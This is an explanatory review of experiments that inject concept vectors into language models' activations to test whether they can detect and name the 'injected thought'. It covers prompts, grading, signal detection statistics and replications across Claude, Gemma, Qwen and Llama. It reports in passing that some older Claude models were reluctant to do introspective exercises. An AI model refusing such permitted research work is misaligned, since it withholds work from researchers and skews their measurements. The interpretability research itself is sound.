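Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. At low strengths, Opus 4.1 usually denied that there was an injection. At high strengths, it showed what he calls "brain damage", in which the concept took over the reply. For example, injecting "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Still stronger injections often produced garbled text. Strengths 2 and 4 worked best, but the model still succeeded on only about a fifth of trials. It also missed some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for others, so low strength alone does not explain every miss.

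The usable range of strengths can shift when researchers modify a model. Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests. The modified model became less coherent at high strengths, so they mostly tested it at strength 2 instead of 4.

The range of suitable strengths is hard to predict, so it is better to test several than one. If models report an alteration steadily more often as its strength increases, the reports are unlikely to be random. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi et al., 2026) tested two alterations that carry no concept at several strengths. Dropout sets a random share of activations to zero, and Gaussian noise adds random numbers to them. Without an alteration, every model reported one at most 12.6% of the time. At the highest noise level, most models did so at least 95.9% of the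 time. The increase shows that the answers depend on the alteration, although a growing tendency to answer yes to any question could produce the same result.

### Choosing the tokens

Lindsey continued the injection while the model answered. This helps the model name the concept, but it also pushes every word of the answer towards the concept, even if the model hasn't detected the injection.

Lederman and Mahowald measured the effect of continuing the injection into the answer by stopping it at the end of the question. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but at layers 50 to 90 it mentioned the concept much less often. Injecting only during the prompt therefore loses little in a test of detection, and it removes one direct influence on the answer. Continued injection may, however, account for much of the apparent success in tests of identification.

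An experimenter can also restrict the injection to one sentence, as Hahami and colleagues do, or to a single token, as Zou and colleagues do. The model can then report where the alteration is, as well as whether there is one. A single token gives the model less to detect than a whole sentence, so results from the two designs are hard to compare.

### Random and negated vectors

If a model reports an injection of "bread", it may be responding to the concept or just to the disturbance. Injecting a random vector tests this, because it disturbs the stream without representing any particular concept. The random vector must be the same length as the concept vector, since a longer one would cause a larger disturbance.

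Opus 4.1 was much less sensitive to random vectors than to concept vectors. It detected none until Lindsey made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that length it detected 9 of 100. A random direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost every direction that later layers read, which may be why a random vector has less effect than a concept vector of the same length.

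Zou and colleagues found an even larger difference. When they injected random vectors of the same length as their concept vectors, the models reported an altered position no more often than on control trials. In Qwen3 4B, the rates were 3.37% and 3.33%. They conclude that the models respond to the content of an injection and not merely to its presence. However, the comparison somewhat favored the concept vectors. They had chosen the layer and strength that worked best for concept vectors and kept only the 300 words whose vectors the model located most accurately, but they did not select the random vectors.

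Rubin and colleagues' results also suggest that models are not generally insensitive to random vectors. Half of their trials used concept vectors and half used random ones, and their model located 89.6% of all injections. It must therefore have located at least 79.2% of the random vectors, even if it located every concept vector. They altered every token of a sentence and offered no "none" option, which may explain why random vectors were detected so much more often than in Zou and colleagues' test.

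Negated vectors test whether the sign of the injected vector matters. Lindsey found that at strength 4 they worked about as well as the originals. This is surprising if the model detects concepts, because the opposite of "bread minus the average word" has no obvious meaning. With both random and negated vectors, the words the model claimed to notice, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. The model probably invented them, even if it had detected the injection.

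Macar and colleagues found something similar in Gemma. They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. The model detected both injections in 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% for pairs of concepts it usually missed. If detection depended only on how far a vector pointed along one direction, the model could not detect both a vector and its opposite.

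### Why some concepts are easier to detect

Lindsey compared five kinds of concept in Opus 4.1: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". He did not test why, but suggests that the mechanism may be sensitive only to certain directions. That would explain why results vary by concept, but not why the model does better with abstract nouns.

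Abstractness can't fully explain which concepts are detected, because Gemma showed nearly the opposite pattern. It was best at detecting concrete, distinctive things, such as garlic and thunderstorms, and never detected irony, karma or scepticism. But it also never detected pillows or silk, so concreteness wasn't enough for detection. Vector length was only weakly related to detection in Gemma.

Macar and colleagues found that the concepts Gemma detected tended to lie along a direction associated with words like "facts" and "knowledge", while those it missed tended towards "confused" and "ambiguous". They suggest that factual concepts stand out more when injected out of context. An abstract concept may also blend into a conversation about thoughts. After an injection of "irony", for example, Gemma denied noticing anything but compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke. These explanations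 are reasonable for Gemma, but they would also suggest that Opus 4.1 is bad at abstract nouns, when it is in fact good at them for unknown reasons.

### How the setup can produce misleading results

Steering with a vector may change more than its label suggests. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) amplified features that seemed to represent an AI's disclaimers about itself, judging by the texts that activated them most. This made Qwen adopt a contemplative voice and Gemma write as "we". *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) likewise reports that steering with a single feature rarely changes only the intended behavior.

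In a detection test, the model might respond to an accidental property of the vector instead of the intended concept. It might also correctly name something else the vector contains and get no credit for it. Lindsey recommends obtaining vectors in several ways. If the model detects every version of the "bread" vector, its success is less likely to be due to an accidental property of one version.

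Researchers can also exaggerate a detection rate by trying many settings and reporting the best one using the same trials. Suppose a model's true detection rate is 10% at each of 40 combinations of layer and strength, and a researcher runs 50 trials at each. By chance alone, the best combination will show a rate of about 20% on average. However, this selection can't produce detections from a model that never reports injections. Lindsey also tested his five categories of concept at the layer he had already chosen, and Opus 4.1 had some success with all of them.

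The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of trials and report results from another. Zou and colleagues chose theirs on separate groups of tokens, though their results apply only to words they had selected for being easy to locate. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their main setting after seeing the full set of results. Lederman and Mahowald kept only strengths at which detection reached at least 25% at some layer. For Llama 405B, this left strengths 7 to 10 from the tested range of 3 to 11, so an average over them describes only settings where detection was already known to work.

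Incoherent answers can also distort the rate. Suppose 100 injections produce 20 reports of an injection, 20 denials and 60 answers that make no sense. Counting the 60 as failures gives a detection rate of 20%, and leaving them out gives 50%. Lindsey counts incoherent answers as failures, as do Macar and colleagues. Lederman and Mahowald leave them out because they consider them uninformative about introspection, and report coherence separately. They accept settings where as few as 5% of answers are coherent.

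Researchers can defend either counting incoherent answers as failures or excluding them. The first method measures how often an injection leads to a usable report, while the second measures how often the model detects an injection when it can still answer. The trials left after exclusion may be those where the vector had the least effect. Control trials rarely produce nonsense, so excluding incoherent answers can raise the hit rate while barely changing the false-alarm rate. To judge the difference, readers need the number of incoherent answers at each layer and strength.

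## Asking the model, scoring its answers, and the rates found

After choosing an alteration, the experimenter must decide how to ask about it and which answers to accept. These decisions can change the result as much as the choice of model. Attempts to repeat Lindsey's test on Llama 3.1 405B have produced success rates from 0% to 31.7%.

### The injected-thought prompt

In Lindsey's prompt, the speaker says he is a researcher who studies how language models work internally. He explains that the "thoughts" are patterns he has found in the model's neural activity that correspond to concepts, and then announces the injections and the control trials. Lindsey wrote the model's reply, "Ok", himself as a prefill. The researcher then announces trial 1 and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

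Researchers first explain to the model what to look for and that "no" will often be the right answer. They start the injection just before the question, so the model reads the whole explanation in its normal state. Each conversation contains only one trial, so the model cannot learn from feedback during the test, as with the monkeys that each made a single decision. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used ten different trial numbers in the question and sampled ten answers for each.

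Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without any explanation. It said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers on injected trials suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. In one, after Lindsey injected "amphitheaters", it described architectural spaces layered within its processing. This vaguer question produced more yes answers than the one with an explanation, but fewer that Lindsey could connect to the injection.

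*Latent Introspection* reports that a more informative prompt raised the detection rate in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.3% to nearly 40%.

A model may also say no because it has learned to deny having any thoughts. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) found that this habit depends partly on the chat template, the set of markers that software puts around messages to show who is speaking. In eight open models, adding the template produced more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and fewer statements such as "I feel". In three of the models, adding a particular direction to the activations increased the disclaimers, and removing it reduced them. Researchers should therefore use the same template on injected and control trials, and count denials of having any thoughts separately from denials of an injection.

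### What counts as a success

Under Lindsey's rule, an answer succeeds only if the model says it detects an injected thought, correctly names the concept, reports the detection before or as it mentions the concept, and remains coherent. A closely related concept also counts, so a model can pass by naming shouting when the injected concept is capital letters.

The requirement about order excludes answers in which the model may have inferred the concept from its own output, so an answer that begins with the concept fails even if the rest is correct. The requirement to name the concept excludes answers in which the model answers yes by chance or because the injection has made it more likely to agree.

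The rule also rejects some answers that suggest the injection had an effect. After an injection of "ocean", one model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Lindsey counts this as a failure, but he acknowledges that the model may have detected the injection and something else, such as an impulse to refuse, may have stopped it from saying so.

Requiring both detection and identification makes a success more convincing but a failure harder to interpret. A model that detects every injection but never names the right concept scores zero, the same as one that detects nothing.

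### How the grading model can err

Lindsey had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. He gave it the question, the answer and the injected word. In one prompt he asked whether the answer was coherent, and in another whether it reported an injected thought and then correctly identified it. An answer had to pass both checks to count.

The grader is given the word Lindsey injected, so it may find a connection that another reader would miss. After an injection of "secrecy", Opus 4.1 answered that it might have noticed a thought related to concealment, hiddenness or privacy, but that this could also be its own reflection on the task. Lindsey includes this among his examples of the model noticing a concept. But hiddenness is a natural topic in a conversation about secretly injected thoughts, and a grader given the word "secrecy" could easily give the answer too much credit.

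He avoided this problem in a different experiment by giving the grader the model's answer and a list of ten words, including the injected concept, and asking which word was closest to the answer. The grader did not know which word was right, and guessing would have succeeded only 10% of the time. The same method would work for scoring identification in the injected-thought test.

The grading instructions are also looser in one place than the rule they are meant to apply. They require the model to state clearly that it noticed an injected thought, but they list "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the concept as an acceptable answer. A model could give this answer because the injection pushed it towards the concept, without having noticed anything unusual.

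Small grading errors matter when successes are rare. Suppose a model succeeds on 5% of trials, and the grader wrongly passes 5% of the failures. The measured rate will be about 9.8% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05), nearly double the true rate. Researchers can check for this by grading some answers by hand. They can also give the grader answers from control trials, along with a word that nobody injected, and see how often it reports a match.

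### The rates in Claude models

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injected trials. Lindsey ran 50 trials at each setting, so 20% is about 10 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. That range doesn't account for his reporting the best of many settings.

He tested nine production models, the versions that Anthropic offered to users. The two Opus models had the highest success rates, and among the other seven, the more capable models were not consistently better. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials.

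Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" versions, which start from the same base models but were trained to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. Some of these often gave false alarms, reporting injections on control trials. The helpful-only version of Opus 4 most often named "apple" or "elephant" in its false alarms. But the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 succeeded on injected trials significantly more often than they gave false alarms. Some of the older production models were reluctant to do introspective exercises, so they may have reported fewer injections than they could have.

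Lindsey compared the models by subtracting each model's false-alarm rate from its success rate. The base models generally had fairly high false-alarm rates, and none scored above zero.

This net score penalizes models that are bad at naming concepts, because a success requires naming the right concept, while any claim to detect an injection on a control trial counts as a false alarm. A base model that said yes on 60% of injected trials and 30% of control trials, but never named the concept, would score −30 points even though it said yes twice as often on injected trials. The base models therefore failed Lindsey's full test, but they may still have been able to detect injections.

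### Separating sensitivity from willingness to say yes

A model can raise its hit rate just by saying yes more often. Psychologists have the same problem with people who report faint tones or lights, and they handle it with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each trial produces some amount of internal evidence, and that the subject says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies from trial to trial but is higher on average when there is something to detect.

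Let H be the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread on both kinds of trial, then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average evidence on altered trials and on control trials, measured in standard deviations. It is zero when the model answers yes equally often on both. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the model tends to answer no.

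Suppose a model has 20 hits in 100 injected trials and no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is close to the result for Opus 4.1. The formulas do not work directly, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each number of trials:

H = 20.5/101 = 0.203, so z(H) = −0.83

F = 0.5/101 = 0.005, so z(F) = −2.58

This gives d' = −0.83 + 2.58 = 1.75 and c = (0.83 + 2.58)/2, about 1.7. The model distinguishes injected trials from control trials fairly well but answers yes only when the evidence is strong, and it gets 60% of all trials right. With the same sensitivity and a threshold at the midpoint, it would answer yes on about 81% of injected trials and 19% of control trials, and get 81% of all trials right. A low hit rate may therefore be due more to caution than to an inability to tell the trials apart.

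A simple difference between the rates would not show this. A model with 60 hits and 40 false alarms, each out of 100 trials, would have the same net score of 20 points, but its d' would be only about 0.5 and its c would be zero. The question about "anything unusual" produced yes answers on 42% of injected trials, more than twice the success rate in the main test, but it also produced 20% false alarms, so its d' is only about 0.6.

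The d' value of 1.75 is less precise than it looks, because seeing no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At a rate of 3%, the chance of that result would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, and d' would be about 1.0. With no false alarms in 1,000 control trials, the corrected d' would instead be about 2.5. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the number of control trials, which take little compute to run.

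The calculation also treats Lindsey's success rate as a hit rate, but he counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the right concept. Opus 4.1 may have detected some injections but misnamed the concept, so its sensitivity to injections could be higher than 1.75.

A single d' also hides differences between concepts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma 3 27B detected 38.2% of injections on average across 500 concepts. Over 100 trials per concept, it detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. A more lenient threshold might not raise the detection rate for those 63, so the projected 81% above is best read as an illustration of the theory, not a prediction about Claude.

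### Replications and their scoring rules

Lederman and Mahowald used a similar prompt on two large open models, with 821 concepts and tens of thousands of injected trials. They had Claude 3 Haiku grade coherence, detection and identification separately. Their detection rate includes every coherent answer that reports an injection, whether or not it names the right concept.

Singh and colleagues write that Vogel reproduced Lindsey's finding in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with suitable prompting, and that Rivera and Africa trained another Qwen model specifically to notice injections. *Introspection or entropy?* also reproduces the effect in open models, then tests whether a general shift towards answering "yes" explains it.

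An independent researcher who applied Lindsey's full rule to Llama 3.1 405B found no successes at all. The table compares these results.

| Study | Model | What counts as a success | Success rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Detection, then the right concept, in a coherent answer | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | Detection | 38.2%, averaged over concepts | 0% |
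| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3 235B | Detection, among coherent answers | 53.9% at the best layer | 0 of 30 |
| The same | The same | Detection and the right concept, among coherent answers | 13.9% at the best layer | 0 of 30 |
| The same | Llama 3.1 405B | Detection, among coherent answers | 31.7% at the best layer | 0 of 50 |
| The same | The same | Detection and the right concept, among coherent answers | 12.9% at the best layer | 0 of 50 |
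| Independent replication | Llama 3.1 405B | Lindsey's full rule | 0 of 400 | 0 of 80 |
| Rivera and Africa, as reported by Singh and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B, trained for the task | Detection | 95.5% | 0% |

On detection alone, Qwen3 235B and Gemma appear to do much better than Opus 4.1, but most of this advantage disappears when they also have to name the concept. Qwen's best rate falls from 53.9% to 13.9%. When Gemma detected an injection, it named the concept correctly 46.9% of the time for concepts it seldom detected and 66.1% for those it detected most reliably. It must therefore have both detected and named between 18% and 25% of all injections, close to the rate for Opus 4.1. Lindsey's requirement about order could lower Gemma's figure further.

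The small number of control trials also makes Qwen's result less certain. Its corrected d' is about 2.2, but 0 false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. At that rate, d' would be about 1.4.

### Why one replication on Llama failed

The failed replication used two of Lindsey's concepts, love and capital letters, mostly at layer 84 of Llama's 126. Llama wrote coherently at low strengths but did not mention the concept, and at high strengths it reliably named the concept but wrote nonsense. The researcher tested more closely spaced strengths around the transition between these two patterns and found none at which Llama did what Opus 4.1 had done.

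The scoring rule explains part of the difference from Lederman and Mahowald's 31.7%. Their figure includes reports that named the wrong concept and excludes incoherent answers, which Lindsey's rule counts as failures. But changing the rule alone would not reduce their 12.9% for detection with the right concept to 0 of 400, unless most of the answers were incoherent or in the wrong order.

The choice of layer probably explains much of the rest. The independent researcher copied the depth that worked best for Claude, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and later tried layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results for Llama at layer 30 and their worst at layers 70 and 80. At layer 80, Llama both detected and named the concept in only 0.7% of coherent answers. At that rate, 400 trials would produce fewer than three successes on average, and none about 6% of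 the time. Lindsey's stricter rule would make zero successes even more likely.

The replication also had limits that its author acknowledged. It tested only two concepts, which is too few because a model can detect some concepts nearly always and others never. It used a compressed version of the model to fit on rented hardware. Compression stores the model's numbers less precisely, which may have changed how it responded to injections.

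The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from something specific to Anthropic's post-training. The result is weak evidence for this, because the experiment did not test the early layers where Llama performs best. The result does show that copying Lindsey's prompt, scoring rule and relative depth is not enough to reproduce his result in another large model.

### Newer and closed models

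Lindsey ran his experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so his rates do not cover that model or its successors. The two most capable models he tested did best, but it is risky to infer that newer ones would do better still. He cautions that the Claude models differ in many ways besides capability, and the other seven showed no clear trend.

Outside researchers cannot settle this by repeating the test, because they have no access to the activations of closed models such as Claude. Shiller reran existing experiments on a wide range of models and concluded that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection in open models. He thinks it is now up to researchers inside the companies to show that their models are different. They could start by publishing detections and correct names separately, along with enough control trials to measure a low false-alarm rate.

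## Ruling out a tendency to say yes or to talk about the inserted concept

Control trials have no injection, so they can show that a model says yes regardless, but not that the injection itself pushes it towards yes. Such a push would raise the hit rate, leave the false-alarm rate at zero and give a high d', even if the model had detected nothing. Researchers test for this bias by keeping the injection and changing the question.

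### Unrelated questions

Lindsey injected his concept vectors into Claude Opus 4.1 while asking it unrelated yes-or-no questions that it normally answers with no. The injections did not make it say yes more often. Its answers stopped making sense at high strengths, but they still made sense at strength 2, one of the two strengths that worked best in his main test. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, reports a similar result. When the correct answer to a factual question was no, the models said yes at most 8% of the time with a concept injection, and 5% to 10% of the time with a random injection or none.

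Victor Godet, a physicist at the French research organisation CNRS, argues in *Introspection or confusion?* that such checks can miss the bias. He asked Mistral 22B, an open model, whether it detected an injected thought and whether it believed that 1+1=3, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as answers. He added a vector for capital letters at the last token of the prompt and measured the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". This difference rose on both questions as he increased the vector's strength, with the same pattern across layers. At a strength of about 6, the model answered yes to the detection question and no to the sum, which a test that only counted answers would have scored as a success.

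The reason is that equal changes in g can have very different effects on the answer. If yes and no are the only options and the temperature is 1,

P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

Suppose an injection raises g by 4 on every question. A detection question that starts at −3 moves to 1, and the probability of yes rises from 5% to 73%. A question about an obvious falsehood that starts at −10 moves to −6, and the probability rises from 0.005% to 0.25%. The same increase in g makes the model usually say it detects an injection, while it still almost never says that 1+1=3.

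Godet found the same pattern in smaller Qwen and Llama models and attributes it to confusion. But his prompt did not explain what an injected thought was, and he reports only one control question. A commenter who repeated the test on two Gemma 2 models, with Lindsey's prompt and word vectors, got mixed results. With "sandwich", answers to the detection question moved towards yes well before answers to the control question did. The separation was less clear with "water", and with "confusion" the two moved together. Clear separations were more common in the larger model. Godet has become less sceptical since small models did well in his test of whether they could locate an injection.

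*Introspection or entropy?* compared changes in g on a larger scale, with 50 concepts in 14 open models. For each injection, it subtracted the change on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" from the change on the detection question. The average difference was 0.013, practically zero, but this average describes hardly any of the models, whose differences ranged from −2.83 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen to +4.14 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

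The paper proposes that injections weaken whatever answer the model was confident about. The more confident a model's no answer to a question, the further an injection moves it towards yes. If that is right, injections should also move confident yes answers towards no. The paper tests this with reversed questions, such as "Is the Earth round?" and "Was this a control trial?" Obvious yes answers weakened in several models, including Gemma 27B and Qwen 235B. But they became firmer in Mistral 123B, and Qwen 14B became more likely to call an injected trial a control trial. Across all the questions, though, the starting value of g predicted most of the change.

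If this explanation is right, the subtraction can also mislead. Suppose an injection shrinks every gap by 40%. A factual question at −10 moves up by 4, and a detection question at −3 moves up by only 1.2. The difference is −2.8 only because the two questions started at different gaps, so a negative score is not evidence that a model failed to detect anything. Shrinking alone also cannot make yes the more likely answer on average, since it stops when g reaches zero. It could explain a model that says yes on a third of injected trials, but not on most of them.

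One of the *Latent Introspection* researchers objected that the injections continued while the model answered, which adds noise to the yes and no logits. *Latent Introspection* injects only into an earlier part of the conversation.

Lederman and Mahowald asked their two large models 20 unrelated questions, with 750 injected trials for each. They injected the ten concepts that each model had detected most often, so any tendency to say yes that helped detection should have appeared here. Without an injection, Qwen3 235B answered no to 18 of the questions. With injections, it still said yes less than 3% of the time on 17 of those 18. On the other one, which asked whether it had a special interest in fruits, it said yes 22.7% of the time.

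They also looked at the layers in between with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into scores for words as if that layer were the last. On the unrelated questions, injections mostly left the ratio of "yes" to "no" at or below its normal level. On the detection question, the ratio in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its normal level, even on trials where the model then denied an injection.

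These results don't fit the idea that injections weaken every firm answer, at least in these two models. A general push towards no would fit better. It would also explain why Qwen 235B's confident yes answers weakened in *Introspection or entropy?*, and why Llama answered yes only 30.1% of the time to a question about diamonds to which it had previously answered yes. If injections do push answers towards no, the models answer yes to the detection question despite that general effect.

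### Questions that resemble the detection question

An injection might still make the model more likely to say yes only when the prompt talks about researchers, experiments and altered minds. Lederman and Mahowald therefore wrote questions that should be answered no but that copy the wording of the detection prompt, including the statement that half of the trials are controls. In one, the researcher claims to be able to give the model the sensation of having hands. In another, the model has to say whether Donald Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow.

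| What the researchers asked Qwen3 235B | Injection | Yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it detects an injected thought | Layer 30, average of five strengths | 53.9% |
| Whether it has hands it can feel | Layer 30, strength 6 | 29% |
| Whether Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow | Layer 30, strength 6 | 16.3% |
| Whether it has a special interest in fruits | 15 layers, five strengths | 22.7% |
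| Whether it gets tired | 15 layers, five strengths | 1.5% |
| Whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the moon | 15 layers, five strengths | 0.1% |

Without an injection, Qwen always gave the right answer about the cow. The injection and the wording together therefore produce a substantial bias toward yes that doesn't appear with ordinary factual questions. If the same bias applies to the detection question, it could account for 16 to 29 of the 54 percentage points, though this estimate is rough because the injection strengths differ.

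The answers about hands may not be pure bias, however. A model that detects something odd, and whose prompt says a researcher may be giving it hands, could interpret the oddity as a sign of hands. It would then have detected the injection but misinterpreted it. This explanation is less plausible for the cow question, which is therefore the better control.

In the most damaging control, Lederman and Mahowald showed Qwen and Llama a transcript of the detection test and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into the model in the transcript. The transcript contained no evidence either way. Qwen and Llama were themselves under injection when they answered. At many layers, they said yes about the other model roughly as often as they did about themselves, and at some strengths more often. At those layers, a model's yes to the question about itself is weak evidence that it detected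 anything about itself.

At some earlier layers (20 to 35), with strengths of 5 and 6, Qwen answered yes clearly more often when asked about itself than when asked about the other model. In the first version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. They later found that prompt length was a simpler explanation for much of the gap, because the prompt about the other model included a transcript and was far longer. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, its yes rate at the early layers dropped to about the same level as for the other model.

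Lederman and Mahowald then shortened the question about the other model, "Chat". The yes rate rose sharply but often remained significantly below the rate for the ordinary question. The advantage for questions about the model itself is therefore smaller than the first comparison suggested, and it depends on an unfamiliar three-party conversation format. They no longer put much weight on it.

Injections at early layers pass this control partly because a long prompt suppresses yes answers there, for reasons that remain unclear. Injections at later layers plausibly fail because the network has few layers left in which to determine whose state the question is about. Anything that makes "yes" more likely would then do so for every question about injected thoughts. Researchers using this control should match the two prompts in length and report the result for each layer, because an average would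 mix layers that pass with layers that fail.

### Causal bypassing

Even a model with no bias toward saying yes could give a correct report that does not depend on the state it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe this problem in most experiments in which researchers change a model and ask it about the change, because the change may produce an accurate report directly. For example, training a model to take risks may also teach it that it is risk-seeking. If it then stopped seeking risks, it would still describe itself as risk-seeking.

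In an injection experiment, a model with a vector for bread in its activations may name the concept as "bread" without noticing anything about its own state. Lindsey gives a similar example of a model that says it is thinking about "love".

Morris and Plunkett thought that simply asking the model whether it detects an injection avoided this problem. A vector for capital letters has nothing to do with the idea of receiving an injection, so they saw no way for it to produce the claim "I detect an injected thought" except through the altered state. To their knowledge, only Lindsey's experiment had effectively ruled out causal bypassing, and only for detection. Lindsey uses the yes-or-no question as indirect evidence that the model represents its own state, while they use it as evidence for the more basic claim that the report depends on that state at all.

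They have since added a note that even the detection question might not avoid the problem. A commenter on the same post points out that activation steering is blunt and poorly understood, so something subtler than introspection could cause a yes. The weakening of firm answers reported in *Introspection or entropy?* would be one such cause. It requires only a disturbance large enough to make the model less sure of its no, even if capitals and injections are unrelated in meaning.

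The argument from meaning is also stronger for some concepts than for others. Lindsey's list of 50 words includes "bread" and "denim", but also "secrecy" and "illusions", which are much closer to the idea of a hidden, planted thought. After an injection of "secrecy", a model could say yes because of the vector's meaning, without detecting the injection. Reporting detection rates without such words would help address this.

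### Removing the reason to claim an injection

Lindsey considered another reason a model might falsely answer yes. His original question asks the model to describe the injected thought if there is one, so a model with a tendency to talk about bread could claim an injection because that is the easiest way to mention bread.

To test this, Lindsey changed the end of the prompt to ask the model to describe the injected thought if it detected one, and otherwise to talk about a concept of its choice. A model with a tendency to mention the injected concept could then do so after answering no. The detection rate was 18% in 50 trials, close to the roughly 20% in the main test, and the answers looked similar. This tendency is therefore unlikely to explain most of the successes. But 9 successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate between about 10% and 31%, so the test could have missed a sizeable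 drop in the detection rate.

An experimenter could go further and tell the model that it will lose points for naming any concept. Claiming an injection would then no longer give the model a penalty-free way to mention the injected concept, such as bread. If the model still said yes more often on injected trials, a tendency to talk about the concept could not easily explain it. The penalty would work only if the model still followed instructions during an injection, so the experimenter would need to check separately that the penalty reduced naming.

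Lindsey also tried two open-ended questions, "What are you thinking about?" and "What's going on in your mind?" Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept significantly more often than the other Claude models. He regards these successes as less impressive because an impulse to mention the concept is enough to produce the right answer.

*Did I See It or Think It?* compares how often each model names the concept when asked about its thoughts with how often the concept comes up under steering alone, without that question. Only the excess of the first rate over the second can count as evidence that the model identified the concept. Among the models that followed the steering-only prompt, only Gemma 3 27B named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than under steering alone. Qwen3-VL-8B detected injections well, reporting 61% of concept injections, 9% of random ones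 and none when nothing was injected. But when asked about its thoughts, it named the concept on only 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% under steering alone.

### Whether the model knows what it has detected

Results like Qwen3-VL-8B's suggest that a model can detect an injection without identifying what was injected. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), which injected vectors for pain, found the same pattern in the one condition where Llama detected anything. Lederman and Mahowald make the most detailed case for this view. They argue that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects only that something is unusual, and that it names the right concept only because steering makes that concept likely to come up. They tested this with 821 concepts in four experiments.

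Lederman and Mahowald first looked at which concepts the models named when they guessed wrong. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8%) were "apple". "Dog" came second with 6.0%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen's guesses could be explained by "apple" being its default answer, since it gave the word a probability of 97% when told to name a word without any injection. Llama gave it only 0.01%, so its tendency to guess "apple" must have another source, which Lederman and Mahowald leave open. Qwen's tendency to say "apple" under injection may also explain why it so often claimed a special interest in fruits.

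Wrong guesses other than "apple" were also more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with some access to the content would make wrong guesses related to the injected concept, such as guessing "river" when the concept was "ocean".

Their grading weakens this argument. They told the grading model to be very lenient and accept anything close in meaning, so that "cold" counted as correct for "snow". It would therefore have counted wrong but related guesses as correct, so the remaining guesses were bound to look unrelated. The low number of correct answers is better evidence. Qwen reported 53.9% of injections at layer 30 but named at most 13.9% correctly at any layer, so at least 74% of its reports at layer 30 did not identify the concept, even with this lenient grading.

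Wrong guesses of "apple" were also most common where detection was most convincing. At layers 20 to 35 and strengths of 5 and 6, where Qwen said yes more often about itself than about the other model in the original comparison, "apple" made up more than 85% of its wrong guesses.

The mismatch test in *Introspection or entropy?* supports the same view without requiring models to name the injected concept. Each of the 14 models was asked whether it detected an injected thought about a concept such as "oceans", while either that concept or an unrelated one such as "masquerades" was injected. A model that could identify the injected concept should have said yes mainly when the two matched. The matching vector did not move g towards yes significantly more than the unrelated one in any of the models.

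Some vectors are still easier to detect than others. In earlier experiments, Gemma nearly always detected some concepts and never detected others, and several models were much less sensitive to random vectors. A vector's content can therefore affect whether a model detects it, even if the model cannot report that content.

In the second experiment, Lederman and Mahowald put a hint in the text by replacing the prefilled "Ok" with the name of a concept, so that the model appeared to have answered the explanation with, for example, "Bread." When they injected nothing, neither model ever claimed an injection, even with the odd word in the text. When they injected the concept, the hint improved naming more than detection at every layer. Qwen's detection rate rose most at layer 75, from 22.7% to 34.1%, and its naming rate rose most at layer 35, from 6.1% to 23.8%.

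The zero false alarms are good evidence that the models don't detect injections by spotting strange words in their own replies. The larger gain in naming is less surprising, because anyone who reads "Bread." and has to guess the injected thought will guess bread. The hint reveals the name but not whether there was an injection. Still, the result shows that a correct name can come from a different process than the one that detects the injection.

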